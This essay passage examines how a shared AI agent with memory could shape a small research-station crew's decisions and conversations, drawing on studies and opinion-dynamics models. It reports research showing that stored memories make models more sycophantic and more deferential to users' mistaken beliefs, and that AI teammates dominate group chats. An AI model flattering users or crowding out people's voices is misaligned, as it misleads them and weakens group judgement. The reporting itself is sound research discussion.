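The loss can be avoided. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary of about the same length that kept both sides of the conversation. Sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and scores on a separate test of factual recall rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. But their method had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they expect the summaries to get worse as a history grows, as it would over a winter of station chat.

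In a group, the notes also have to record who said what and whether a decision still stands. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated workplace chats in which people argued, replied to one another in threads and sometimes reversed a decision. The best of the five memory systems answered 46% of the questions correctly, while a plain keyword search of the original messages scored 43% and beat the other four. On questions about changed decisions, none of the memory systems got more than 27% right, and Mem0 got under 5% because it stored new statements next to obsolete ones without identifying which applied.

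These scores overstate how often a memory would fail in daily use, since the researchers kept only questions that an ordinary search-based system had got wrong. They did not test Claude Tag, but a note that was not updated after a trial ended in May is the kind of case the tested systems got wrong.

### Where the agent keeps the note

In July 2026, Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* described memory from public channels as shared automatically across the whole workspace, while each private channel kept its own store. By the autumn, Anthropic had changed this so that every channel, public or private, has its own notes. Claude can also save separate workspace notes, which it reads in every channel but can add to only from public ones. Anthropic still described the design this way in early December, when the product was in public beta.

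Suppose Wen and Malik open a private channel for the laboratory and post the drift readings there each morning. Under these rules, what Claude learns from the readings stays in that channel's notes. Oskar's sentence went into the public channel, so if Claude saved it as a workspace note, Claude will read it even when Wen asks a question in private. This protects confidences, as most crews would want, but it also keeps doubts voiced only in private out of the shared memory, and the least powerful members may have the most reason to keep their doubts private. No study in this literature has tested whether shared memory over-represents the views of confident people for this reason.

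Small advantages at each step between a remark and its later use would multiply. Suppose a remark gets used only if somebody writes it down, the agent saves it, the note goes somewhere the others can use it, and the agent retrieves it when it matters. If Oskar's remarks have a 90% chance at each step and Wen's have 70%, the chances of passing all four are 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% for Oskar and 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% for Wen. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the steps are independent, which they may not be. But the example shows why checking one step at a time could make the agent's memory seem nearly fair even when it heavily favors some people.

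### Coming back as a fact

When the agent repeats the note in August, it uses its own neutral wording. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on fleets of AI agents, lists "provenance collapse" among the ways a shared memory can fail. Provenance is the record of where a memory came from. Without it, Hana doesn't know that the sentence was Oskar's, so she can't ask him what he meant.

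Wrong attribution can be worse than none. "The crew decided" credits six people with a sentence that one of them wrote. In experiments by Imel and colleagues, each line of the memory carried tags showing which agents had held that fact, and the model making the decision gave extra weight to facts with many tags. The tags were uninformative because the researchers had assigned the facts to the agents. In tasks where the widely shared facts were misleading, removing or shuffling the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. The experiments included no people, who might or might not discount such tags better than the models did.

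The agent can also bring up the note unprompted, because Anthropic has Claude consult its memory when deciding whether to speak. If Malik turns the laboratory heating on one night in July and mentions it in the chat, a proactive agent might remind him of the crew's decision, and Wen would then be arguing against what looks like a rule.

### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

Researchers have studied agreeableness more than any other effect of stored history, but nearly always with one user at a time. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks and send it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply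 as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user might have done something wrong.

With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised these rates by an estimated 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, while adding the full conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. For these three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations, which fits what Bensal and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profiles.

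GPT 5.1 showed no reliable change with either kind of history. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profiles. The effect therefore depends on the model, and newer models may not show it.

A remembered belief can also change answers to plain factual questions. Xiang and colleagues put a user's familiar but mistaken belief before a question, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the user's mistake rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a stored user profile alone lowered the quality score for sycophancy by 2.08 points, and retrieved memories alone lowered it by 0.56. Using both lowered the score by less than the sum of the two.

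Stored history can also change how a model treats different people. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about understanding emotions, and adding a user profile significantly changed the performance of 11 of them. It also found that several strong models performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users who faced economic or social barriers. Profiles of disadvantaged users changed the models' answers more often.

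*PersistBench* (2026) includes test cases in which the memory records that the user is an expert, and these may be the most relevant to a crew. In these cases, models deferred to the user's earlier opinions even when those opinions were clearly wrong. If a shared agent's notes describe Oskar as the person who understands heating, the agent might defer to him in the same way on whether cold harms Wen's instruments, even though the instruments are her field.

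These experiments are all about a model agreeing with the person whose history it holds. They don't test whether one member's remembered opinion changes the answer another member gets. If it does, Hana would get an answer tilted towards Oskar's opinion, and she would be less likely to notice this than if the agent were flattering her.

### Asking the agent instead of each other

The psychologist Daniel Wegner coined the term transactive memory in 1987 for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. At the station, only Hana needs to remember how much morphine is left, as long as the other five know that she does. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) divides the process into encoding (learning who is good at what), storage (keeping that knowledge up to date) and retrieval (going to the right person for an answer). *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) says a working system needs members to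 specialise in different things, trust one another's expertise and coordinate how they use it.

*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a theory in which people add an AI agent to this system once the agent has shown that it can do a task well enough. The agent then becomes another entry in the directory, and perhaps the one everybody tries first.

When Pieter asks Hana whether a dented tin is safe, he gets an answer and is reminded that she knows about food poisoning, and she learns that some of the tins are dented. If he asks the agent instead, the answer may be just as good, but Hana learns nothing about the tins. *When AI Joins the Team!* raises the possibility that software developers might similarly consult colleagues less and gradually lose track of who knows what. But *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* cites a 2023 finding that access to AI knowledge led team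 members to share more suggestions and information with one another.

A simplified calculation shows how slowly such a loss could develop. Let $K_t$ be how well the crew knows who knows what in week $t$. Each week they learn an amount $a$ from asking one another, and they forget a fraction $f$ of what they knew:

$$K_{t+1} = (1-f)K_t + a$$

The level settles at $a/f$, which is 100 when $a = 5$ and $f = 0.05$. If the agent's arrival halves how often people ask each other, $a$ drops to 2.5 and the level falls gradually towards 50. It is still about 74 after 14 weeks and about 57 after nine months. These numbers are made up, but under any similar assumptions a one-day experiment would detect almost no change.

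Edward Anderson of the University of Texas at Austin, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis built a fuller model of this kind in *AI-human learning systems* (2025). They simulated how individual, collective and AI knowledge affect one another over five years, drawing on earlier work with software engineering teams. According to *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, productivity under a typical set of assumptions rose steeply to 12.5 times its starting level. It began to fall after six months. Three years later it was roughly 75% below its peak, at about three times the starting level.

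In the model, AI helps people get better at their own jobs, and at first the whole team learns faster. As people specialise, they find it harder to discuss the joint task, and their shared understanding declines. That slows individual learning too, because individual and shared knowledge are assumed to help each other grow. Forgetting overtook collective learning after about five weeks, while productivity went on rising for months. This timing is the most worrying part for a crew, because Ruth could look at the station's output in June and see nothing wrong.

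Those five years were simulated, and the size of the rise and fall depends on the model's assumptions. The teams also ended up well above where they began, so the result is a poor argument for doing without AI. The harm in the model comes from specialisation, which private assistants could cause just as a shared agent with a memory could. Anderson suggests that teams might spend more time in meetings or occasionally rotate their duties. The six already have dinner together, which may help in the same way if they still talk about their jobs there.

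### The case for a good memory

*Hivemind* (2026) points out that human directories go stale and that groups then quietly abandon them, whereas an AI memory can record decisions and the reasons for them without anyone maintaining it. People also forget selectively. If the instruments do fail in September, five of the six may sincerely remember worrying about them all along.

Memory can strengthen a true belief as readily as a false one. In the conversations Bensal and colleagues generated where the simulated user was right, models given notes from Mem0 or MemOS corrected their answers to about 87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong, compared with 72% when they had the full conversation. On the science questions, models given notes from the three memory systems corrected their answers in 38% to 43% of cases. If Wen's warning gets into the notes, it could have as much influence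 as Oskar's sentence.

Pooling people's histories may help those who rarely use the agent. *From Personal to Collective* (2025) reports that adding a collective memory improved results by up to 18% for the least active quarter of users. The added memory also reduced errors for very active users, whose personal histories had made the model's predictions too narrow. Pieter, who writes to the agent twice a week, might get better answers because of what the others have told it about the station. But the collective memory in the paper summarised a large population. In a crew of six where one man writes twenty messages a day, the pooled history could consist mostly of his messages.

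A record can also restore credit to the person who first suggested an idea. If Malik suggests a better way to store fuel filters in April and Ruth proposes the same thing in June, the agent could find his original message and point out that he suggested it first. Before each meeting, Ruth could ask the agent which objections nobody had answered. Because the agent can reread old sessions, it could bring up a worry that everyone passed over when Malik first typed it in halting English. Nobody has tested whether agents do this reliably or whether crews would welcome it.

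### Inspecting and correcting the notes

Anyone in a Claude Tag channel can ask Claude what it remembers about the channel and tell it to correct or forget an entry. An owner of the organisation's account can also view, edit and delete the memory files. Wen can therefore read the note about the heating and fix it without Ruth's permission.

She does have to know that it exists. Anthropic recommends reviewing the notes regularly, perhaps weekly, because an entry from a few weeks ago may describe an owner or a convention that is no longer current. Users of another shared agent, Team Agent, complained about stale documents and a memory they could not see into. Everyone in the channel can change the notes, so Oskar can change this one back. The crew's argument about heating would then move into the agent's memory, where fewer people would see it.

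Removing an entry does not erase it either. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* explained that Claude no longer reads a forgotten entry, but earlier versions of the memory stay in storage until somebody deletes all the data for that channel or workspace. By December, Enterprise customers could set sessions to delete automatically after 30 or more days without activity. That setting removes the transcripts but leaves the memory, so a note can outlast the transcript that would have shown it to be wrong, although the original messages may survive in Slack. Data exports don't include the memory, so a crew that wanted to study its agent's notes after the winter would have to copy them some other way.

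A fairer note about the heating might read: "4 May: Oskar proposed lab heating off at night to save fuel. Wen objected that instruments drift. Two-week trial; Wen reports on 18 May." It names both people and includes a date after which someone should check it. It is also several times as long as the agent's note, and Anthropic advises keeping entries short because long ones crowd out the others.

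## Who speaks and who is heard

Wen's objection to the cold laboratory could get into the agent's notes only because she spoke up at dinner and the others took her seriously enough to agree to a trial. Not everyone in a group has an equal chance to speak up or be taken seriously. Long before an agent joins, members have ideas about whose opinion is worth asking for, and those ideas affect what the agent gets to read.

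### How a ranking starts and lasts

Status characteristics theory explains how people who barely know each other settle whose opinion counts. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) starts from more than a dozen studies of groups making decisions. In ward rounds at a psychiatric hospital, the most passive resident doctor spoke more than the most aggressive nurse. In B-26 bomber crews, pilots influenced decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. Pilots kept this advantage when they were wrong, and even when the task was to make up a story.

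Rank, occupation, age and sex can each be a diffuse status characteristic, meaning that people think it better to be in one category than another, expect particular skills from each category, and judge its members in general terms, for example as clever. People then apply that general judgement to unrelated tasks, because they treat the characteristic as relevant unless they already believe it isn't. Berger and colleagues call this the burden of proof process. Someone who is sure that academic rank and athletic ability are unrelated won't expect a professor to beat a student at basketball, but nobody has such a belief about an unfamiliar task.

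Malik is the youngest at the station and writes in his second language. Neither fact affects how well he can estimate the remaining food, but the theory predicts that the others will expect a little less of his estimate than of Oskar's. This prediction applies only when a group works together on a question with better and worse answers and members may adopt each other's opinions, so it covers the estimate but not jokes at dinner.

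The expectations show in who gets a chance to speak, who takes it, how the others judge what they hear, and who changes whose mind. These are closely correlated. In the groups that the psychologist Robert Bales observed, people who started the most activity also received the most, and members tended to rank them highest for ideas and leadership.

Such a ranking is hard for the group's members to disprove. Suppose Oskar and Malik each suggest 20 repairs over the winter, and 14 of each man's suggestions would work. If the crew tries 18 of Oskar's and two of Malik's, it will see about 13 successes from Oskar and one or two from Malik. The crew's experience will then seem to confirm that Oskar has better ideas.

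Berger and colleagues mention some evidence that categories such as age and occupation matter most in groups without a long shared history. Six people who have lived together since February should therefore rely on them less by August. But they gave each other chances to contribute based on first impressions, and part of what they have learned about each other since then comes from those chances.

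### Where an agent enters the loop

An agent could affect all four kinds of behaviour. If it asks Malik in the channel what he makes of the temperature log he has been keeping, he gets a chance to speak. If it answers Oskar's suggestion with a page of calculations and Malik's with one line, the difference looks to everyone like a verdict on the two ideas and can lower Malik's standing in the group. A summary that mentions "Oskar's plan" but omits Malik's correction to it affects who gets the credit, and probably whom the crew asks next time.

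The agent can also take chances to speak that would have gone to people. When Ruth asks it how long the flour will last, Pieter doesn't get to answer, and nobody learns that Malik had also worked it out.

Claude Tag considers whether a person would be better suited to respond than it is. An agent that judges this from old messages may pick up the crew's ranking of its members as well as their skills, because the history contains more from the people the crew already listens to. But its memory could also counter that ranking, since specific evidence can override a general expectation. A record showing that Malik's last four food estimates were the closest would be such evidence.

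These claims are inferences from a theory about people. Nobody has studied the loop over months in a group that shares an agent, though experiments with robots tested parts of it before chat agents could join group conversations.

### Robots that drew people out

In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) had groups of three people play a collaborative game with a robot. The robot made vulnerable remarks, such as admitting a mistake, in some groups, and made neutral remarks or stayed silent in others. People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked more with one another and divided the talk somewhat more equally.

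In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, each team had two insiders, one outsider and a robot that gave verbal support. When the robot directed its support at the outsider, the outsider contributed more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer backchannels, the short responses such as "yeah" and "mm-hm" that show a speaker someone is listening. The robot's support seems to have replaced some of what the insiders would have given.

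If that happened at the station, Malik might speak more often and still feel less heard, because the encouragement would come from the agent and no longer from Wen. He could also be worse off than before if someone turned the agent off in July. The robot experiment was too short to test that. The paper ends with the question of whether designers should encourage robot behaviour that suppresses people's kindness to each other.

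The same paper cites earlier work by Tennent and colleagues as an example of a robot improving how a group interacted. The robot, a tabletop microphone, turned towards people who were saying little. An agent in a text chat can't turn towards someone, so the closest it can come is writing their name, which is much harder to ignore. Pieter might not mind a microphone turning his way, but a group message asking why he has been so quiet could embarrass him.

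### Scoring a conversation

To tell whether an agent changes who is heard, researchers need something better than a count of messages. Dowell, Nixon and Graesser (2018), in *Group Communication Analysis*, offer a method that takes a chat log and gives each participant six scores:

- **Participation** is how far a person's share of the messages lies above or below an equal share.
- **Responsivity** is how closely a person's messages relate to what others have just written. (It applies to every participant, unlike an agent's responsiveness, which is about how well it answers.)
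- **Social impact** is how closely other people's next messages relate to what the person wrote.
- **Internal cohesion** is how closely a person's messages relate to their own earlier ones. A moderate score suggests a developing line of thought, while a very high one suggests repetition.
- **Newness** is how much a person adds that nobody has mentioned yet.
- **Communication density** is how much meaning a person conveys per word.

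Participation is simple arithmetic. If person $a$ wrote $m_a$ of the $n$ messages in a group with $k$ participants, the score is

$$\hat{p}_a = \frac{m_a}{n} - \frac{1}{k}$$

The first term is the participation share, which is one member's fraction of all messages. Suppose the six members at the station write 200 messages in a week, 60 of them by Oskar and 10 by Malik. An equal share would be one sixth, or about 0.17, so Oskar scores 0.30 − 0.17 = +0.13 and Malik scores 0.05 − 0.17 = −0.12.

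Adding an agent changes these scores even if nobody behaves differently. If it posts another 100 messages and counts as a seventh participant, Oskar's score drops to +0.06 and Malik's rises slightly to −0.11. The group now looks more equal, although Oskar still writes six times as much as Malik. To learn how the agent affected the people, a researcher also has to calculate the shares among the people alone.

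The scores for responsivity and social impact depend on meaning. Dowell and colleagues compare messages by latent semantic analysis, which learns from a large body of text which words tend to occur together. It can therefore rate "the generator is low on diesel" as close to "how much fuel is left?" even though the two sentences share few words. For any two people $a$ and $b$, the method looks at every case in which $a$ wrote a message $\tau$ places after one of $b$'s, and averages the similarity $s$ of the two messages:

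$$\xi_{ab}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_t p_a(t)\, p_b(t-\tau)\, s(t-\tau,\, t)}{\sum_t p_a(t)\, p_b(t-\tau)}$$

$p_a(t)$ is 1 if $a$ wrote message $t$ and 0 otherwise. If Hana often picks up what Malik has just raised, the average is high and counts towards her responsivity and his social impact.

Similarity is only a rough sign that somebody listened. Malik's social impact goes up if Oskar writes that his idea about the fuel filters is ridiculous, but it hardly moves if Ruth writes "good, do it", even though she has given him what he wanted. The method also doesn't cover anything the six say at dinner. It works well for comparing many conversations in the same way, and Dowell and colleagues applied it to three collections of group chats with 2,429 participants.

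### Two people and a talkative AI

Dowell now publishes as Nia Nixon and works at the University of California, Irvine. Her group has since used the method on teams that include an AI, so the method and much of the evidence here come from the same researchers.

Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and an AI based on GPT-4. The teams had 20 minutes to imagine that they had crashed on the moon or in a cold wilderness and to rank 15 salvaged items by their importance for survival. Everyone had a random nickname, and the AI had instructions to be friendly and share its insights. These were the average scores:

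| Measure | AI | People working with it | People in all-human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | +0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Internal cohesion | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Newness | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Communication density | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Responsivity | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Social impact | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

In a team of two students and an AI, the AI wrote about 40% of the messages and each student wrote about 30%. The AI's messages were also nearly three times as long as the students', despite an instruction to keep them short, so it wrote roughly two thirds of all the words. It repeated itself a lot and added less new content than the students did.

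The differences in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. Although the AI dominated the channel, it did not get measurably more uptake than anyone else, and the students working with it did not get measurably less uptake than students in all-human teams.

In the transcripts, the AI acted like a chairperson, proposing how to sort the items, setting priorities and repeatedly asking for agreement. Students often answered briefly and went along with it. But they also used it as what Choi and colleagues call a "secretary", telling it to go over the list again or put the items in order, and they asked it to confirm whether an item really mattered. When one student praised the team with the slang word "fire", the AI took it literally and explained that fire can't burn on the moon.

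Students who worked with the AI used more words about social matters than students in all-human teams. Choi and colleagues interpret this as people moving into a more social role. The difference is less certain than the published significance level suggests, because the comparison appears to treat messages from the same person as independent evidence.

The group's later experiment, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), is more worrying. Graffius (2026) describes it in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI named Clever Lamarr (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), and 17 had three students. Each team spent 18 minutes on a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI again talked the most and added the least that was new. This time, students in the teams with an AI also responded less to one another and reported less belonging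 and lower status. These differences appeared early in the session. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued the students felt.

One experiment found people responding less and the other didn't, possibly because the tasks and models differed. The experiments may also have scored responsiveness differently. Responsivity in the GPT-4 study covers everything a student responds to, including the AI, so students could have responded to each other less without lowering their scores.

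The design of both experiments also exaggerates what an agent might do at the station, because the AI took a person's place, whereas the crew would gain an agent without losing anyone. In an all-human trio with equal shares, each student's two teammates write two thirds of the messages. In a team with an AI, each student has one human teammate, who would write only a third even if the AI wrote no more than its share. Some of the damage may therefore come from losing a person, regardless of what replaced them. Graffius raises this objection too, and a fair test for the crew would compare six people with the same six plus an agent. Graffius adds that nobody experimentally varied how much the AI dominated, so students who felt unvalued may have withdrawn and left it more room. Only three men were in the teams with an AI.

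Other research points in a similar direction but doesn't settle the matter. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams, while the AI talked more than the people did. As the task got harder, all-human teams talked slightly more and teams with an AI talked less. If that carried over to a generator failure, the crew would talk less when they most needed to hear from each other. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, all-human teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively.

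### Five weeks with Alex Ivy

Each of these experiments took one session. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams through five weeks of an undergraduate course. Of the students, 48 agreed to the use of their data. Each team kept the same members and chatted with an AI teammate named Alex Ivy for about ten minutes a week. Alex Ivy could step in without being asked. A separate program monitored the conversation and prompted it to speak when, for instance, the group was agreeing too fast or someone had gone silent.

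Nine randomly chosen teams got a Cognitive Agent, which challenged quick agreement with what-if questions and brought up people the group had forgotten to consider. The other eight got a Supportive Agent, which invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out contributions everyone had passed over. The Supportive Agent was not allowed to propose solutions or judge ideas, so in the terms of status theory, it only gave people chances to speak.

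The platform limited the agent to roughly 30% of the turns so that it would not crowd people out. That is still a little more than an equal share, which would be 25% in a team of three students and the agent.

In every session, students found the Supportive Agent less helpful than the challenging one, a large gap of about one and a half standard deviations. In the spoken reflections they recorded after each session, some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Students also rated each week whether team members had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Yet on this measure, teams with the Supportive Agent started below the other teams and finished above them. They also used fewer positive words in their reflections than the other teams at the start, and more by the end.

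With only 17 teams, a pattern like this could easily arise by luck. To test this, Nixon and colleagues shuffled the labels "Cognitive" and "Supportive" among the teams 10,000 times. A crossover as strong as the real one appeared in about 1.5% of the shuffles for the ratings and 1.7% for the positive words. But they had noticed the crossover in the same data they used to test it, so they describe these tests as robustness checks, not confirmation.

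Students' trust in AI before the course predicted neither their helpfulness ratings nor how those ratings changed. The ratings rose in sessions where the agent wrote more and fell where it wrote less, so a company that tuned its agent to get high ratings could end up with the talkative teammate of the 20-minute experiments. It would also have dropped the Supportive Agent after the first week.

The students may also have adapted their language to the agent. From the first session on, they used more social words when replying to the Supportive Agent, which Nixon and colleagues interpret as an immediate adjustment to its role. This is the weakest of the study's main findings, because the difference was only marginally significant and its confidence interval includes zero.

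### Support, or a common nuisance?

Perhaps the Supportive Agent did what its designers intended. Drawing in quiet members takes time to work, because they have to learn from repeated experience that the others welcome what they say. One would expect a slow rise if the teams gradually learned to do on their own what the agent had been prompting them to do.

But the teams may also have bonded over disliking their agent. Nixon and colleagues raise this possibility, and their data fit it. The less helpful a team found its agent, the more its collaboration ratings improved (a correlation of 0.64). However, teams with the Supportive Agent both disliked it more and improved more, and 17 teams are too few to separate the effect of disliking an agent from the effect of the Supportive Agent itself.

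An earlier experiment makes this rival explanation more plausible. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) used pronouns as a sign of how strongly people identified with their group. People bonded more when an unhelpful AI had a robotic voice, which made it easy to treat as an outsider, but cohesion stayed low when the AI sounded human and was harder to exclude. However, students in the five-week study used "we" and similar words more over time, whichever agent they had. If shared annoyance had been the main cause, we might expect faster growth in the teams with the more annoying agent.

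If the agent's support caused the improvement, Ruth should want an agent that gives better support. If the nuisance caused it, the crew's unity would depend on having something to complain about together, and a better agent would remove the benefit. Silencing the agent for a few weeks might help her find out, since habits the crew had learned from it should last longer than jokes at its expense. Nixon and colleagues did not test what happens after an agent is removed.

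The researchers excluded the third session because of a technical fault and a sixth because its task instructions were much longer. That left sessions one, two, four and five, or about 40 minutes of chat per team. They also revised the agent after the first session, partly because it seemed to contribute little, and loosened the limits on both roles. This revision could explain the difference between the roles if looser limits helped one more than the other, though the researchers argue that it can't because both roles changed at the same time. The Supportive teams' low starting point comes from the first session, the only one that used the old version.

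No team worked without an AI, so the study can't show that either agent was better than none. It also measured how well students thought they were collaborating, and a team can feel that it builds on everyone's ideas while the same person stays quiet. The survey included questions about unequal conversation, but the main findings aren't based on them.

Alex Ivy also had no memory of individuals. It kept its role from week to week and could notice when somebody fell silent during a session, but it could not tell that the same student had been silent the week before. An agent with accumulated memory would recognize this, and it could learn that Malik speaks up more readily in writing after dinner and ask him then. It could also store a note that Malik is quiet, stop expecting much from him, and pass that expectation on to the replacement crew in November. The experiment does not show which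 is more likely.

### More messages are not more voices

People wrote more in group chats that had an AI agent, according to Meng, Xie and colleagues' *GCAgent* (2026). The system puts AI characters into group chats on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, where it ran for more than 350 days. In a comparison of chats with and without it, agents raised the number of messages by 28.8%, the readership of messages by 11.1% and the share of active groups by 4.0%.

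Meng and colleagues don't report how those messages were divided among members or whether the increase includes the agents' own messages.

A 29% rise in messages can come with almost any change in who speaks. Suppose the six people at the station write 100 messages a week: 40 by Oskar, 20 by Ruth, 15 by Hana, 12 by Wen, 8 by Malik and 5 by Pieter. An agent arrives, and the total rises to 129. If Oskar writes all the extra messages, and writes them to the agent, his share rises from 40% to 53%, while Malik and Pieter's combined share falls from 13% to 10%. If Malik and Pieter write the extra messages instead, their combined share rises to 33%.

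Some details of the deployment make uneven use plausible. People called the agents by typing an @ and a name, so the agents mostly answered those who already wanted to write and could not draw out those who didn't. Just over 12% of users started a conversation with an agent when they joined a group that had one. Retention was above 30% the next day and above 10% after a week. If a few enthusiasts kept using the agents while the others lost interest, the extra messages would have come from a small part of each group.

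These groups also differed from small teams with a job to do. About 65% of the weekly users were minors, and 97% of the more than one million agents people created were for entertainment or companionship. The two most popular work-like agents, a group leader's secretary and a question-answering expert, sent an average of three messages per user. Ruth's crew would use their agent for fuel and medicine as well as for company, so she could not assume the same rise in messages, let alone that Pieter would write any of them.

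## How small influences on words and opinions add up

An agent can change what a crew thinks without changing how much anyone writes. Suppose the six people at the station want to keep 100 drums of diesel in reserve for the spring, and the agent recommends 200. They discuss fuel every Sunday, and each time the agent repeats its figure and everyone gives it a little weight. By November the crew might want 120 drums or 186. The result depends more on whether people keep returning to their first opinion, and whether the agent changes its figure too, than on how persuasive the agent is on any one Sunday.

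### Two models of changing opinions

The standard model of this slow movement is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) traces it to the social psychologist John French, who wanted to measure social power, a person's ability to influence what the group ends up believing. DeGroot later proposed a more general version for merging experts' probability estimates.

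In the DeGroot model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, x_j(k)$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is member $i$'s opinion in week $k$, and the influence weight $w_{ij}$ is how much member $j$'s opinion counts when member $i$ updates their own. Each person's weights, including the one on their own current opinion, add up to 1, so any weight Pieter gives the agent reduces the weight on his own opinion or somebody else's.

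In the 1990s, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a permanent attachment to the opinion a person started with:

$$x_i(k+1) = \lambda_i \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, x_j(k) + (1-\lambda_i)\, x_i(0)$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is the person's susceptibility to influence. When it is 1, the model is the DeGroot model again, and when it is 0, the person's opinion never changes. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the starting opinion as private and fixed, and the changing opinion as the one a person expresses. On that reading, Hana could argue for 130 drums on Sunday and still privately think 100 is enough. According to the 2017 tutorial, the Friedkin-Johnsen model is unusual among opinion models because experiments with small and medium-sized groups support it.

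### Three versions of one winter

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all six start at 100 drums and treat the agent alike. How they weight one another then makes no difference.

Suppose the agent always recommends 200 drums and each member gives its figure a weight of 0.05. On the first Sunday, the crew's figure moves 5% of the way to the agent's, from 100 to 105. A week later it moves 5% of the remaining 95, to 109.75. Each week leaves 95% of the previous gap, so after 26 weeks about 26% of the original gap remains ($0.95^{26} \approx 0.26$) and the crew wants about 174 drums.

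This happens because nothing pulls the crew back. On that assumption, the crew eventually ends up at the agent's figure, and the weight affects only how long that takes. With a weight of 0.01, the crew would close 23% of the gap in 26 weeks.

Now suppose that each round also gives a weight of 0.1 to the starting view and divides the other 0.9 as before. The agent's weight falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The crew stops moving where the pull of the agent balances the pull of the starting view, which is at

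$$\frac{0.045}{0.045 + 0.1} \approx 0.31$$

of the gap, or 131 drums. More Sundays would not take it any further. The ratio of the two pulls decides the result, so a crew that gave its starting view a weight of 0.05 would settle at 49% of the gap.

The final case removes the attachment and lets the agent give way too, with a weight of 0.2 on the crew's view. Each week the crew moves 5% of the way towards the agent, and the agent moves 20% of the way towards the crew. The agent always moves four times as far as the crew, so they meet at 20% of the gap from the crew's starting view, or 120 drums. The result here depends on how quickly each side gives way. If both used a weight of 0.05, they would meet in the middle.

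These are the shares of the original gap that the crew has covered in each version:

| Week | Agent never moves | Crew stays attached to its starting view | Agent moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 14% | 14% |
| 13 | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| 26 | 74% | 31% | 20% |
| 39 | 86% | 31% | 20% |

After one week, the three crews are within half a drum of each other, so a researcher who measured the first week's change perfectly still couldn't tell which column a crew was in.

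### Why a real crew would depart from the table

Members will not all give the agent the same weight. Suppose only Oskar listens to it, with a weight of 0.05, and the six otherwise count each other's views equally. If the agent never changes its view, the other five want 19 more drums after 26 weeks because they listen to Oskar. If Oskar's opinion makes up half of what everyone takes from the crew, they want 47 more. An agent that influences the highest-status member can therefore change the opinions of people who never consult it.

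A stubborn person can limit the drift. If Wen insists on 100 drums all winter and the others give her the same weight as the agent, they settle at 150 instead of 200.

It is also unclear whether a real agent would hold its view or give way. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) simulated conversations among language models and found that most of the models changed their opinions roughly as the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models predict. The weights differed between language models, and Mistral Large fitted worst. In the DeGroot model, the final belief is a weighted average of the starting ones, but *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), which reports 764 experiments on eight topics, found that the language models' final beliefs barely depended on their starting ones.

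One possible explanation is that training leaves a language model with a usual opinion that it returns to. The station's agent might then accept 120 drums in May and recommend 200 again in June. Its memory could have the opposite effect. If its notes record that the crew keeps 120 drums, it may repeat that figure from then on. A model that grows more agreeable as its stored history grows would adopt the crew's view even faster. Both studies involved only language models talking to each other, so neither can establish how an agent would behave with six people and notes from a whole winter.

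Very small attachments to starting views can also change the outcome. Pironti (2018), in *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model*, showed that when these attachments are close to zero, the group nearly agrees, but generally not on the opinion that the DeGroot model predicts. In the example of the agent that gives way, if the crew puts a weight of just 0.01 on its starting view, the two no longer stay at 120 drums. Both eventually return to 100, because the crew's starting view is now the only fixed opinion. But this takes years, and after 39 weeks the crew would still be at about 115. For a group that breaks up in November, the speed of the change may matter more than the final opinion.

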